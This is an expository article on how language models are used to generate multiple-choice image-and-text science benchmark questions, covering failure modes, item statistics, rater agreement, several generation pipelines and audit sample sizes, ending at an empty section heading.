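# Generating scientific image-and-text benchmark questions with language models, and how reliable the questions are

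## What a benchmark question consists of and how its quality is measured

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare AI models. Many scientific benchmarks pair each question with an image, because much of the evidence in science is in charts, scans and micrographs. They test vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on a task called visual question answering (VQA). Until recently, people wrote most of these questions or used simple programs to fill in fixed templates. Researchers now increasingly have language models write them. The resulting benchmark's reliability depends on the quality of its individual questions.

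### The parts of an item

*VeriSciQA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents 20,272 multiple-choice questions about figures in research papers. One question shows an evolutionary tree with a percentage at each split. According to the caption, the percentage is the probability of that split, estimated by resampling the data 1,000 times. The question asks for the approximate percentage at the least certain split and offers 50%, 70%, 90% and 100%. Six of the seven splits are labeled 99.8% or higher and the other is labeled 89.7%, so the answer is 90%.

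An *item* is one such question with everything a tester needs to ask and score it: the image, question text, options and reference answer. The question text is the *stem*, the answer marked as correct is the *key* (here 90%), and the wrong options are the *distractors*. In *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) write an item as a triple (v, q, C), where v is the image, q is the question and C is a set containing the answer and N distractors. They set N = 3 because four options is the most common arrangement.

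Distractors are used largely to make scoring easier. When models answer in their own words, somebody has to decide whether "sedan" counts as "car". Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of scoring on VQAv2, a widely used set of open-ended image questions. GPT-4o scored 32% under the official word-matching rules and 88% after people corrected the scores. With multiple-choice options, scoring only requires comparing letters, but a careless set of options can point to the correct answer.

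The language model that writes items, the *generator*, starts from a *seed*, which is the checked source material. For the evolutionary tree, the seed was the figure, its caption and the paragraphs of the paper that cite it. A *verifier* is a model that checks items, usually by trying to answer them. Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 draft the stem and key from the text alone, and GPT-4o, which saw the figure, add the distractors. Their verifier, o4-mini, answered each surviving candidate three times with the figure in view, and they kept the item only if at least two answers matched the key. Many projects use simpler *zero-shot* generation, in which the model gets instructions and source material but no worked examples or extra training. Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues (2025), in *MicroVQA*, describe this as the standard way of turning experts' questions and answers into multiple-choice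 items.

### Why people automate the work

The earliest method used templates. A programmer writes a sentence with a blank in it, such as "Which line reaches the highest value in panel __?", and a program fills the blank and looks up the correct answer in the data behind the chart. This takes little work, and the answer is right as long as the data are. But fixed formats limit variety, as Li and colleagues note about two template-based sets, FigureQA and SciFiBench. Fixed formats can also make a test easier than it looks. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, a model can succeed by matching text patterns when test items share their wording with training examples.

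Experts write more varied questions, but slowly. A question for MicroVQA, which tests reasoning about microscope images, took a biologist 30 to 40 minutes to write. Li and colleagues' procedure yielded up to 1,200 verified questions a day.

A benchmark can also become *saturated*, meaning that the leading models all score near the top and it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 widely used benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that reports their figures, gives a saturation rate of 54.5% for benchmarks older than five years and 42.9% for those younger than two, a smaller difference than one might expect. Developers may stop reporting scores on a saturated benchmark, as may have happened with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. *Benchmark-Based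 Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) records that several models score above 90 on MMLU and that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no score on it, but notes that a developer may leave a benchmark out for other reasons.

Another problem is leakage, or contamination. Published test questions, both text and images, end up on the web and then in training data, so a model may have been trained on the answers. *MMBench-Live* (2026) cites an estimate from the report on Meta's LLaMA-2 model that over 16% of MMLU questions had leaked. It also cites controlled experiments in which even limited leakage inflated scores, especially for larger models.

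New questions solve the problem of leakage for a while, whether a person or a model writes them, and a generator can produce them quickly and cheaply. They help with saturation only if the generator can also write hard questions, because questions that every model answers correctly can't be used to rank models, even when they are new.

### How an item can fail

Zhang and colleagues require an item to have exactly one correct answer that nobody can find trivially. An item can fail these requirements in several ways.

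The answer key may be wrong. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical question in MMLU whose keyed answer is that blood lactate falls during intense exercise, when it actually rises. In a Thai exam question, the software that read the printed page mistook the Thai numeral for seven for a three, which left no option with the right count.

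A question may have two defensible answers. Truong and colleagues found this problem in questions about what is "second most common", where the correct answer depends on the place and year, but neither is given in the stem.

Some items can be answered without their image. ArXivQA, an earlier collection of model-written questions about paper figures, contains one that shows a figure and asks what "exponential moving average" refers to, which anyone who knows the term can answer without looking. The phrasing of a question can also hint at the answer. *From Pixels to Prompts* gives the example of questions that begin "Do you see a", to which the answer is very often yes. A clue in the text that lets a model pick the correct answer without the image is a *language shortcut*. The usual way to look for one is a *blind test*, in which a model answers the item without the image.

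Other questions can't be answered from their image alone. Li and colleagues rejected one about a robot that picks up blocks with faces on them. It asked how much more often the robot chose a certain face under one command than under another, with 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% as the answer choices. The chart's axis had lines only at 0, 50 and 100%, which is too coarse to tell these answers apart. The generator had worked from the text of the paper, which the test-taker never sees.

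A question can also be trivial. One ArXivQA question asks for the main subject of a picture of an elephant near water, and one of the distractors is four skiers posing. The picture comes from a figure about how a model represents images.

An item has *validity* if a test-taker can answer it, it has one correct key, and it tests what its makers meant it to test. The elephant item fails the third condition. A valid item can still be too easy, so Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) assess validity and difficulty separately in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*

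A free-text answer can be scored wrongly even when the question is sound. Truong and colleagues found an automatic grader that accepted $7 but rejected $7.00. They reviewed 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and found about 30 invalid, nearly all because of grading faults.

### Why a test tolerates fewer errors than training data

Training data also contains faulty items, and models often improve despite them. Li and colleagues checked 100 ArXivQA items by hand and judged 37 faulty. Yet when they trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on about 20,000 ArXivQA items, its average over four outside measures rose by 0.8 percentage points. The model gained 5.4 points on plain description of charts but lost 1.4 on questions that require reasoning about them.

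Errors matter more in a test than in training data. A single bad training example has little effect among thousands, and a later test can show whether it did any damage. A bad test item counts directly toward the score, and there is normally no further test to expose the mistake. Suppose a test has 1,000 items and 50 of its answer keys are wrong. A model that knows every true answer scores 95%. A model that gets 30 of the sound items wrong but gives the same wrong answer as the key on all 50 faulty ones scores 97%.

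In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in ten standard datasets were wrong. Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on the two image sets where they tested this, but larger models reproduced the systematic mistakes more than smaller ones did. On ImageNet, one of the two, the small model ResNet-18 would have outperformed the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if the prevalence of originally mislabelled images had been just 6% higher.

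About 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a benchmark for language models, are invalid, and Truong and colleagues report that revising the test moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest place to second place. Models already score near the maximum on GSM8K, so the effect of the invalid questions could easily be larger than the real differences between models. Gill and colleagues argue that imperfect synthetic data may improve training but is unacceptable in a benchmark.

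### Difficulty and discrimination

Some faults in a question show up in the pattern of right and wrong answers. Examiners have long summarised this pattern in two numbers when testing people, and *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) applies both to questions that language models wrote.

*Difficulty* is the mean of the results over all test-takers, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The name misleads slightly, because a lower value means a harder item. *Discrimination* is the correlation between the results on the item and the scores on the remaining items. If x is a model's result on the item (1 or 0), s its score on the rest of the test, and x̄ and s̄ the averages over all models, then

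discrimination = Σ(x − x̄)(s − s̄) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(s − s̄)²]

where each sum runs over the models. Take five models and two items:

| Model | Score on the rest of the test | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 80 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 70 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 60 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 50 | 0 | 1 |

Three of the five models answer each item correctly, so both items have difficulty 0.6. The models' scores average 70. For item A, the numerator is 8 + 4 + 0 + 6 + 12 = 30 and the two sums under the square root are 1.2 and 1,000, so its discrimination is 30/√1,200, or about +0.87. For item B, the numerator is −30, so its discrimination is about −0.87.

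Difficulty alone does not distinguish these items, but item B looks very suspicious because the models that do best on the other items fail it, while the models that do worst pass. A wrong answer key would produce this pattern, since strong models would lose the point by choosing the true answer and weak models would gain it by choosing the wrong option marked as correct.

The score must leave out the item being judged. An item's covariance with the total score equals its own variance plus its covariances with the other items. The variance is never negative, so on a short test it can make a bad item's covariance with the total positive. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) uses the term "item-rest" for measures that avoid this.

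Truong and colleagues explain why a sound item should have a positive value. If a single total score captures all the test's information about a model's ability, then the chance of a right answer must rise with ability on every item, and two quantities that both rise with ability cannot have a negative covariance. This premise may not hold for an item that requires a different skill from the rest of the test, so such an item can have a negative value with nothing wrong in it. Five models are in any case far too few for a firm conclusion. A negative value is therefore only a reason to have a person read the item.

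These numbers do not reveal other faults. If every model answers an item correctly, x never varies, so the denominator is zero and the discrimination is undefined. An item with a language shortcut, which only a blind test would detect, may even look excellent because models that are good with text are more likely to find the shortcut.

### Agreement between raters

In the end people have to read items and say which are faulty, and people disagree. The share of items on which two raters agree is a poor guide to their reliability when faults are rare, since two raters who wave nearly everything through will agree nearly always. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce and divides by the most that anyone could gain over chance:

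kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Krippendorff's alpha* uses the same idea but measures disagreement: alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / chance disagreement). It also works with more than two raters and with graded scales, where a 1 and a 5 can count as a larger disagreement than a 4 and a 5. For both measures, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Li and colleagues first trained their raters on guidelines and 20 practice questions, then obtained alphas between 0.60 and 0.71 on four five-point scales of item quality. Zheng and colleagues got −0.88 when two raters scored how ambiguous items were. They attributed this to the raters using the scale differently and to scores clustering at the top.

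The same two raters also marked whether each of 146 items had a fatal flaw. They agreed on 97.3% of the items, but alpha was only 0.32. Both raters passed 141 items, both flagged one, and they split on four, which makes six flags among 292 judgements. If six flags were scattered at random, the raters would split on about 5.9 items, so alpha is 1 − 4/5.9, or 0.32. Nearly all of their agreement was on items in which neither found a fatal flaw, and they agreed on only one of the five items that either flagged. The rate of fatal flaws is therefore 3.4% if one flag is enough and 0.7% if it takes two.

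## Choosing the source material and having a model write the question

The first step in building a benchmark with a language model is choosing what source material to give it. The model has to make up whatever the material leaves out. The material also determines where the answer key comes from, which may be a person, a calculation or the model's own reading of a picture.

An invented example makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a plot shows how strongly two compounds, A and B, inhibit an enzyme at concentrations from 1 to 10,000 nanomolar (nM), on a logarithmic axis. Pharmacologists call this a dose-response plot. Both curves follow the formula

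inhibition = M × c / (c + h)

where c is the concentration, M is the most inhibition the compound can reach, and h is the concentration that gives half of M. Compound A has M = 60% and h = 10 nM, and compound B has M = 95% and h = 100 nM. So A is more potent, meaning that it works at lower concentrations, but B reaches a higher maximum. At 10 nM, A gives 30% inhibition and B about 9%. At 1,000 nM, A gives 59% and B 86%.

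### Showing a model a published figure

The quickest method is to show a vision-language model a figure and ask it for questions. ArXivQA, the collection that contains the elephant question, was made this way. In *Multimodal ArXiv*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) first gathered 6.4 million images and their captions from 572,000 papers on the preprint server arXiv. They kept only papers recorded as published in a journal or at a conference, assuming that peer review filters out bad figures, and dropped very small images. They then gave 35,000 randomly chosen images to GPT-4V, an early vision-language model from OpenAI, which produced 100,000 usable questions.

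Li, Wang and colleagues prompted GPT-4V for challenging, varied questions that need college-level reasoning and can be answered from the figure. Each response had to include the question, a list of options, the letter of the correct choice and a rationale. The researchers had the captions but supplied only the figure with the prompt, so GPT-4V had to work out the figure's subject, choose a question, read off the answer and write the distractors, all in one response. The answer key is therefore the model's own reading of the figure. The automatic filter checked only format and discarded responses without options or a rationale.

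One of their published examples asks what two experiments measure, and the answer key says "the yield normalized differential". The rationale cites only the axis label, Y_ND. GPT-4V may have expanded the abbreviation correctly, but its rationale gives no evidence for the expansion. The caption would have been the natural place to look for it. When four of the authors rated 100 items, the match between question and figure averaged 0.70 out of 1, while five other qualities scored above 0.90.

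Given the dose-response plot, a model might well ask which compound is more potent and mark B as correct because B's curve ends higher, although the right answer is A. A reviewer who saw only the text would probably miss the mistake, since a rationale such as "B reaches 95% inhibition" is true.

Later projects put more work into the source material. VeriSciQA's generator had the figure's caption and the paragraphs that cite the figure. *SpecVQA* (Shen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) put most of its effort into choosing figures. Its questions are about spectra, the plots that chemists use to identify substances. The project began with 60,000 figures and captions. Rules and a vision-language model cut these to 30,000, manual screening left 20,000, and experts chose 620 whose captions or surrounding text had enough information to support a question. OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then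 drafted five questions and answers per figure, and experts re-annotated them.

*QCalEval* (2026) is a benchmark of plots used to calibrate quantum computers. An expert first annotates each plot. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then independently expand the notes into answers to six questions, writing most of the text. Experts reviewed every case in which the two models disagreed, as well as a random sample of the others, because both models can make the same mistake.

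### Matching figures to captions

A figure's caption already describes it, so a benchmark can use the caption as the answer key without having a model write anything. *SciFIBench* (Roberts, Han and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,000 questions built this way. Half show a figure and ask which of five captions belongs to it, and the other half show a caption and ask which of five figures it describes. The question wording is a fixed template, so only the four wrong options have to be chosen. These come from other papers' figures or captions, or from elsewhere in the same paper.

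Choosing the right caption for a figure is far too easy when the wrong options are random. GPT-4o did so 99.6% of the time on the computer-science questions. Roberts and colleagues therefore used CLIP, a model that converts images and text into lists of numbers so that similar content gets similar numbers. They combined the numbers for each figure and its caption, then took the wrong options from the other pairs whose numbers were closest. With these options, GPT-4o's score fell to 75.4%.

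Close neighbours also create questions with two right answers, because one figure's caption may be true of another. The team removed nearly identical pairs, then read every question in the final set and rejected any that an expert could not answer, such as those whose captions refer to "Exp. 1". They estimated the remaining noise at a few percent at most. From spot checks, they estimated 20–25% noise in a larger, unreviewed set.

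They also favored questions that strong models had answered wrongly. This makes the question set harder, but it probably also raises the share of faulty questions, since strong models tend to be marked wrong when the answer key is wrong. The human check is therefore more important after this step.

For the dose-response plot, the correct caption might be "Inhibition of the enzyme by compounds A and B", and a similar wrong option might add "after 24 hours", with nothing in the picture to show which is correct. Even when the question is sound, a model may answer correctly by matching words on the axes to words in the caption, without understanding what the curves mean.

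### Drawing charts from known data

A program that draws a chart can also calculate the answer to a question about it. Roberts, Han and Albanie made most of the 3,284 questions in *GRAB* this way, with a smaller number of charts drawn by hand. The questions cover 23 properties of graphs, including gradients, interquartile ranges and correlations. For a gradient question, the program chooses the gradient first and then draws a line with that gradient. For a correlation question, it generates random points and calculates their correlation. The wording follows a template, so a language model doesn't need to make up any of the content.

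The program can also vary the difficulty of the questions by putting up to ten functions in one plot and asking for the average of some property, or by asking about a function after up to ten rotations, reflections and other changes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0%, the highest of 20 models from the GPT-4o generation or earlier. Some failures may be due to answer format, since the scorer accepts only an exact match and marks a correct number inside a sentence as wrong.

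A computed answer key is correct for the data, but the picture may not contain enough information to work out the answer. Naiman, Evans and Seo (2026), in *What Lies Beneath*, point out that existing chart datasets with linked data mostly assume that each bar or point stands for one number in a table. In a histogram, a bar shows how many values fall within an interval, so the individual values are lost. They drew 80 histograms of data from up to five overlapping bell curves (Gaussian distributions) and asked for the median and the number of Gaussians.

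If ten bars cover the range from −1 to 1, each is 0.2 wide, so a reader can find the bar that contains the median but not its exact position within that bar. Counting the Gaussians can be impossible, because two with nearly the same centre form a single hump. The sensible answer is then 1, even though the answer key is 2. Two human annotators and GPT-5-nano all made larger errors when there were more Gaussians.

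The same thing can happen with the dose-response plot. A program can use both formulas to write a question about where the curves cross, and the answer is 5,050/35, or about 144 nM. On a logarithmic axis that runs from 1 to 10,000, a careful reader could say only "somewhat above 100". If the scorer accepts only 144, almost everyone fails the question even though its key is correct. The remedy is to ask for no more precision than the plot allows. GRAB asks for a whole number in about three quarters of its questions, and reports repeated reviews of the rendered charts to make sure that people could read them.

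### Giving a text-only question a picture

*Q-Mirror* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2025) converts text-only science questions into illustrated ones, because illustrated questions are much scarcer. The 440 original questions cover 22 disciplines and come from existing benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. A language model finds a passage in the question stem that a picture could replace, swaps it for a placeholder and describes the picture in under 1,024 characters. An image generator then draws the picture. In one successful case, a diagram replaced the text giving the speeds of an electron and a positron before they collided.

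The options and key are unchanged, so the key is as reliable as in the original question, as long as the picture conveys exactly the information in the missing passage.

Wang and colleagues score each result out of 100: 30 points for keeping the original information, 30 for needing both text and image, and 40 for the quality of the text and image. A result passes if it scores above 80. When GPT-4.1 and OpenAI's image generator made a single attempt at each question, 72% passed and the average score was 78.90. The team then built a loop that makes four candidates at a time, has Grok-4, GPT-4.1 and o3 judge them, and feeds the criticism back for up to five rounds. The pass rate rose to 95% and the average score to 85.22.

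Doctoral students in the sciences rated the single attempts, with at least two raters per item, but Wang and colleagues do not say clearly whether people or the three judge models gave the final scores for the items from the loop. If the models did, the 95% is partly a result of the procedure, because the loop keeps revising until those same models give a passing score. Each judge agreed with the human ratings only 61–63% of the time. Human evaluators preferred the revised version in 78% of side-by-side comparisons, which is better evidence of a real improvement.

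An item can also pass when its picture is wrong. Being scientifically accurate and unambiguous is one of four criteria that share the 40 points for quality, so an otherwise good item that fails it loses 10 points and still passes. Only 28% of the single-attempt images met this criterion, and the loop raised this to 54%. In one failed chemistry item, the image generator had to draw four molecules and got all four wrong.

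A text version of the dose-response problem might give the values of M and h for compounds A and B and ask which one inhibits the enzyme more at 1,000 nM. The correct answer is B. If the image generator draws two convincing curves but puts A's plateau above B's, that answer is wrong for the image.

### Sampling the argument of a paper

Scientists seldom reach a conclusion from one chart. To make questions that span several figures, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sci-MMR*, first map a paper's argument as a graph. Its nodes are figure panels and tables, observations read from them, background knowledge from cited papers, and claims. Arrows show which items support which and lead to a single final conclusion.

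A language model drafts the graph. Experts then tie each observation to a region of a figure and reword it so that it states only what a reader can see there. Next, a language model uses a part of the graph that is sufficient to derive one claim to write a question, asking for the claim without revealing it. The reference answer is written separately, using the complete graph. The model has to invent little beyond the question's wording, and the reference answer comes from the paper's own reasoning.

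Few papers and candidate questions survived the whole process:

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Papers collected | 800 |
| Papers that the parsing software could process | 700 |
| Papers with a usable graph | 475 |
| Papers that supplied candidate questions | 300 |
| Automatic check of the graph's structure | Removed 54% of candidates |
| Language model's quality score | Filtered out a further 17% |
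| Expert review | Rejected 25 of 260 questions |
| Final benchmark | 235 questions from 170 papers |

The structural check removed candidates whose chain of support was too short. The quality score covered eight points, including whether the question leads to the right figures, requires the chain of reasoning and avoids revealing the answer. Both percentages refer to the original pool of candidates, and some that failed returned to the pool after revision.

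Experts rejected 25 of the 260 items that reached them after the automatic checks and changed another 90, so 44% were not ready to use. Many changes concerned the marked regions or the graph, but the experts also reworded 55 questions and altered 24 reference answers. Automatic checks on this scale evidently do not replace expert review.

The questions are also less deep than their average of 9.9 "hops" suggests. Li, Yang and colleagues count any arrow in the graph as a hop, including one that links an observation to its figure. Only 110 of the 235 questions have an intermediate claim between the observations and the conclusion. (The 110 comes from dividing the 880 answers on which they measured coverage of such claims by the eight models tested.) The other 125 require the reader to combine observations directly. That can still be hard. GPT-5.5 reached the right conclusion on 67.7% of all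 questions and on 29.6% of the 81 that the researchers classed as hard.

Suppose the paper with the dose-response plot has a second figure, showing that cells stop growing once inhibition exceeds 80%. A question could then ask which compound can stop growth, and from what concentration. Compound A never reaches 80%, and B does so at about 530 nM, so a solver needs both figures. But the key could also repeat an exaggeration from the paper. For example, the paper might call B "the better drug", and the graph might make this the key, although neither figure has data on side effects.

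### Starting from raw measurements

A published figure shows only a selection of the data, and it may be in a model's training set. Several pipelines from 2026 start from the measurements instead. *TimeSeriesExamAgent* (Gwiazda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses heart recordings, share prices and weather data. Its generator writes short Python programs rather than individual questions. Each program selects a recording, fills in a question and computes the correct answer.

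The pipeline runs each program to see whether it works, then has a language model judge the content. A program that fails either check goes back to the generator with comments, up to a fixed number of attempts. Models of different strength then answer the questions, and the pipeline discards any program on which the weaker models do better. An accepted program costs about $0.09 in model fees, or roughly two cents per question with four or five questions drawn from each.

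Here the language model supplies the rule for finding the answer, and the computer applies it. The arithmetic will be right, but the rule may be wrong, which would spoil every question made with it. For example, a program for dose-response data might ask for compound A's IC50, the concentration that gives half inhibition. The answer is 10 nM if "half" means half of A's own maximum inhibition, but 50 nM if it means 50% inhibition. Pharmacologists use both conventions, so every question from the program has two defensible answers unless the stem specifies which one to use.

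*AutoSciBench* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the generator more freedom. The generator is an agent, a language model that can run tools and work through many steps. It first writes a *concept*, specifying a scientific field, a type of data and the operations that a solver must perform. It then writes a *recipe* for the data, question and answer, and carries it out. One example concerns perovskites, a family of crystals. The agent looks up the sizes of the ions in a compound, stores them in one file and a set of classification rules in another, and asks which structure the compound has. A solver must calculate two ratios from the ion sizes and apply the rules.

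The agent computes and verifies the answer key before writing the question. The agent revises the recipe or the concept if trial solvers find a shortcut, or if the question turns out to be ambiguous or too easy. It may also construct its data rather than obtain them elsewhere, so the "raw data" in such a benchmark are not always measurements.

*TerraBench* (2026) contains 403 tasks about the Earth's climate and environment. Some answers come from running a fixed program or simulation, and others from using public data to reconstruct quantities reported in scientific documents. Each task includes its workflow and tool outputs, so other researchers can trace how the answer was reached, which they can't do with an answer key that gives only a letter.

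Experts can write questions about raw data without using a model. For the PrismaX Team's *Scientists' First Exam* (2025), experts chose data in 17 scientific formats, such as protein structures and mass spectra. The team turned the data into images, and experts wrote the questions and answers. The benchmark has 830 questions across 66 types of task.

### Prompts, output fields, quotas and duplicates

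Prompts for generating questions differ mainly in how specific they are. ArXivQA's prompt describes a good question in general terms, while Q-Mirror's prohibits specific flaws, such as a picture that repeats information from the text or uses arrows or highlights to point to the correct option. Such rules are much easier to check than a request for "challenging" questions.

The fields a model is required to output determine what a reviewer can check. A rationale helps because a wrong answer key often comes with an obviously wrong reason, though not always, as the potency example shows. Q-Mirror's output includes the passage removed from the stem, a description of the picture, the new stem and an explanation of why a solver needs both text and image. A reviewer can then compare the removed passage with the picture that replaced it. Naiman and colleagues store the role given to the model, the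 context, the bare question and the answer format separately, so that later users can change one without changing the others.

ArXivQA's prompt does not specify how many answer options each question should have. The number therefore varies, with an average of 4.2, and so does the chance of guessing correctly.

A generator may also return to the same few topics and question types, even when asked for diversity. Quotas are more dependable. iPlotBench, which *Beyond Pixels* (2026) introduces, has 500 program-drawn charts spread evenly over five types, with 15 question templates about extremes, comparisons and the shape of lines. SciFIBench includes only ten questions per task from a single paper that would otherwise have dominated its artificial-intelligence category. GRAB applies its quota to answers, keeping a selection with evenly spread answers from the 250 questions generated per property.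 Without this selection, too many answers would have been close to 0, and a model could have gained points by guessing 0.

Without a quota for each subject, the mix of subjects in a benchmark depends on the seed material. Sci-MMR has 88 physics questions and 34 chemistry questions, so its overall score depends much more on physics than on chemistry.

With a quota of questions per figure, a model that misreads one legend may get several questions wrong. Thirteen questions about one chart, close to iPlotBench's average of 13.4, therefore reveal less about a model than thirteen questions about different charts.

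Duplicate questions waste space and give one skill extra weight. Removing identical text is simple, and SciFIBench began by dropping repeated captions. Questions that mean the same thing in different words are harder to catch. *Multimodal QUD* (2026), a set of questions about figures in research papers, looked for them among the questions on each figure and also removed questions that did not refer to the figure's content, which left 1,250 questions on 243 figures. Kim and colleagues try to prevent repetition by showing the agent its earlier concepts before it proposes a new one. This reduces the number of duplicates that are written and then discarded, but some may still get through, so a check afterwards is sensible.

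### Comparing the routes

For questions with a numerical answer, using real measurements and computing the answer key from them seems like the best compromise, as long as a person checks the rule used to compute the key. No program can compute the key for a question about what a result means, so the key has to come from an expert's judgement or a paper's own conclusion. The Sci-MMR review suggests that an expert is needed even when the key comes from the paper's conclusion.

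| Seed | Cost | Variety | Certainty of the key | Depth of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published figure shown to a model (ArXivQA) | Very low: about three questions per figure from one model | High | Low: the key is the model's own reading | Uneven, and sometimes only label-reading |
| Figure matched to its caption (SciFIBench) | No writing, but a person must read every question | Many kinds of figure, two forms of question | High after the human check, with 20–25% noise before it | Low to moderate |
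| Chart drawn from known data (GRAB) | Programming time, then almost nothing per question | Low: fixed templates | Very high for the data, but the picture may not support it | Can need many calculations, but little scientific knowledge |
| Text question given a picture (Q-Mirror) | Up to 20 candidate images per question, with three judge models | As wide as the original questions | As high as in the original, unless the picture is wrong | Same as the original question |
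| Graph of a paper's argument (Sci-MMR) | High: experts check observations, graphs and questions | Many fields, one general form of question | High after expert review, if the paper is right | Highest: several figures and sometimes intermediate claims |
| Raw measurements (TimeSeriesExamAgent) | About $0.09 per program in model fees | Moderate: four or five questions share a program | High if the rule is right, but a wrong rule affects every question | Moderate, and higher when an agent must analyse several files |

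## Checking a pilot batch by hand: which errors experts find, and how often

A language model can write thousands of questions before anyone notices a fault in its prompt. To guard against this, builders usually generate a small pilot batch, have subject experts read it, and estimate how often questions fail and why. Researchers have audited several finished collections in the same way, and those audits are the best guide to what a pilot is likely to find.

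### The audit of ArXivQA

Before building VeriSciQA, Li and colleagues drew 100 items at random from ArXivQA, a collection that GPT-4V wrote from figures alone. They judged 37 items faulty and assigned each faulty item to one category.

Nineteen of the items contradicted the figure. In one, the task is to find the activation probability at which a curve in a chart of relay network outages is lowest. The answer key gives 0.6, and the rationale describes the curve as falling until about 0.6 and then leveling off. Li and colleagues class this as a misreading of the plotted values.

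Seven questions misrepresented the figure's purpose. The elephant question, for example, treated an illustration of a model's internal representations as a photograph. Six could be answered without the figure, such as the one about what "exponential moving average" refers to. The remaining five required knowledge from elsewhere in the paper. One of these is about which two emotions are least likely to occur together. The answer marked correct is disgust and fear, because that pair has the lightest square, but the question leaves out the paper's explanation of how to read the squares.

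Many of these items have a correct key. There is indeed an elephant near water, and an exponential moving average is a smoothing technique, so a reviewer who checked only whether the answer was true would have passed both items.

Li and colleagues attribute these errors to two causes. One is hallucination, in which the model describes things that the figure does not show. The other is missing context, which they call information asymmetry. The paper's text defines the symbols and explains the experiment, but the model never sees that text and relies on general knowledge instead. They blame hallucination for the contradictions, missing context for the items that need no figure or need outside knowledge, and both for the mistaken purposes.

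The division between the causes comes from reading finished items. It is plausible but untested, because Li and colleagues did not give GPT-4V more context and count the errors again. More context can also introduce new errors, as with VeriSciQA's rejected robot question.

The number of errors in each category is more useful to someone running a pilot than the total number. If most of the errors are misread values, the answer keys need to be computed from data. Printing the caption beside the figure may be enough when most of the errors are unexplained symbols.

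### How precise is 37 in 100?

Another random hundred would probably not contain exactly 37 faulty items. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. The *Wilson interval* is a good choice for error rates because it behaves sensibly when faults are rare. If a share p of n sampled items is faulty, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Over many repeated samples, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true share. With p = 0.37 and n = 100, the expression becomes (0.389 ± 0.097)/1.038, which gives 28% to 47%. So the audit shows that ArXivQA has a serious problem, but not whether a quarter or nearly half of its items are affected.

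The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), gives almost the same answer here, but it is unusable when reviewers find no faults, because the interval then has zero width. The Wilson interval for no faults in 30 items runs from 0% to 11%, so finding none in a pilot of that size is weak evidence that the whole benchmark is free of them.

Precision improves slowly, since halving the width takes about four times as many items:

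| Items read | Interval if 37% are faulty | Interval if 5% are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28–47% | 2–11% |
| 400 | 32–42% | 3–8% |
| 1,600 | 35–39% | 4–6% |

*ListQA* (2026), a text-only benchmark with questions written by people, shows how a larger sample can narrow the estimated error rate when errors are rare. Its builders checked 481 questions and found errors in eight, a rate of 1.7% with an interval of 0.8% to 3.2%.

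An audit's estimate for each type of error is less certain than its estimate for all errors combined. In the ArXivQA sample, five items needed outside knowledge, which is consistent with a rate of 2% to 11% across the collection. Misreadings were clearly common, but the counts for the other three types of error (seven, six and five) are too close to rank them.

### The same question can be a fault or a success

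The people who made a figure are the best judges of questions about it. For *Multimodal QUD*, 17 researchers judged 708 questions that GPT-4o had written about figures in their own papers. GPT-4o had the figure, its caption, the paper's title and abstract, and the paragraphs that cite the figure, and it also answered each question. The researchers accepted 83.6% of the answers and rejected 15.0%. The remaining 1.4% have no judgement.

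The experts also judged whether a reader could answer each question from the figure and caption alone. They said yes for 49.4% of the questions and no for 45.1%.

*Multimodal QUD* collects questions that a figure raises and the paper's text answers, such as why two curves diverge. The 49.4% of questions that can be answered from the figure and caption alone therefore miss its target. The 45.1% that can't be answered that way would be faulty in a benchmark of figure reading. Only 225 of the 708 questions (31.8%) met all three of *Multimodal QUD*'s conditions: the figure is useful, the figure and caption are not enough, and the answer is correct.

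The researchers also agreed much less about whether questions were answerable than about whether the answers were correct. Two of the paper's co-authors independently judged 40 questions. They agreed 97.4% of the time on whether the answer was correct, but only 67.5% of the time on whether the figure and caption were enough to answer the question. After they discussed the guidelines and one of them adjusted their threshold, agreement on answerability rose to 95%. This shows that two people can settle on a common standard, but not that two new reviewers would reach it independently. Most of the other questions had a single judge, so the 49.4% depends a good deal on how strict each judge was.

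The project also tried GPT-5-mini as a judge. It agreed with the researchers on whether answers were correct 82% of the time, well below the 97.4% agreement between co-authors. A stronger model might do better, but testing that would still require human judgements.

### Two experts and 150 public-health questions

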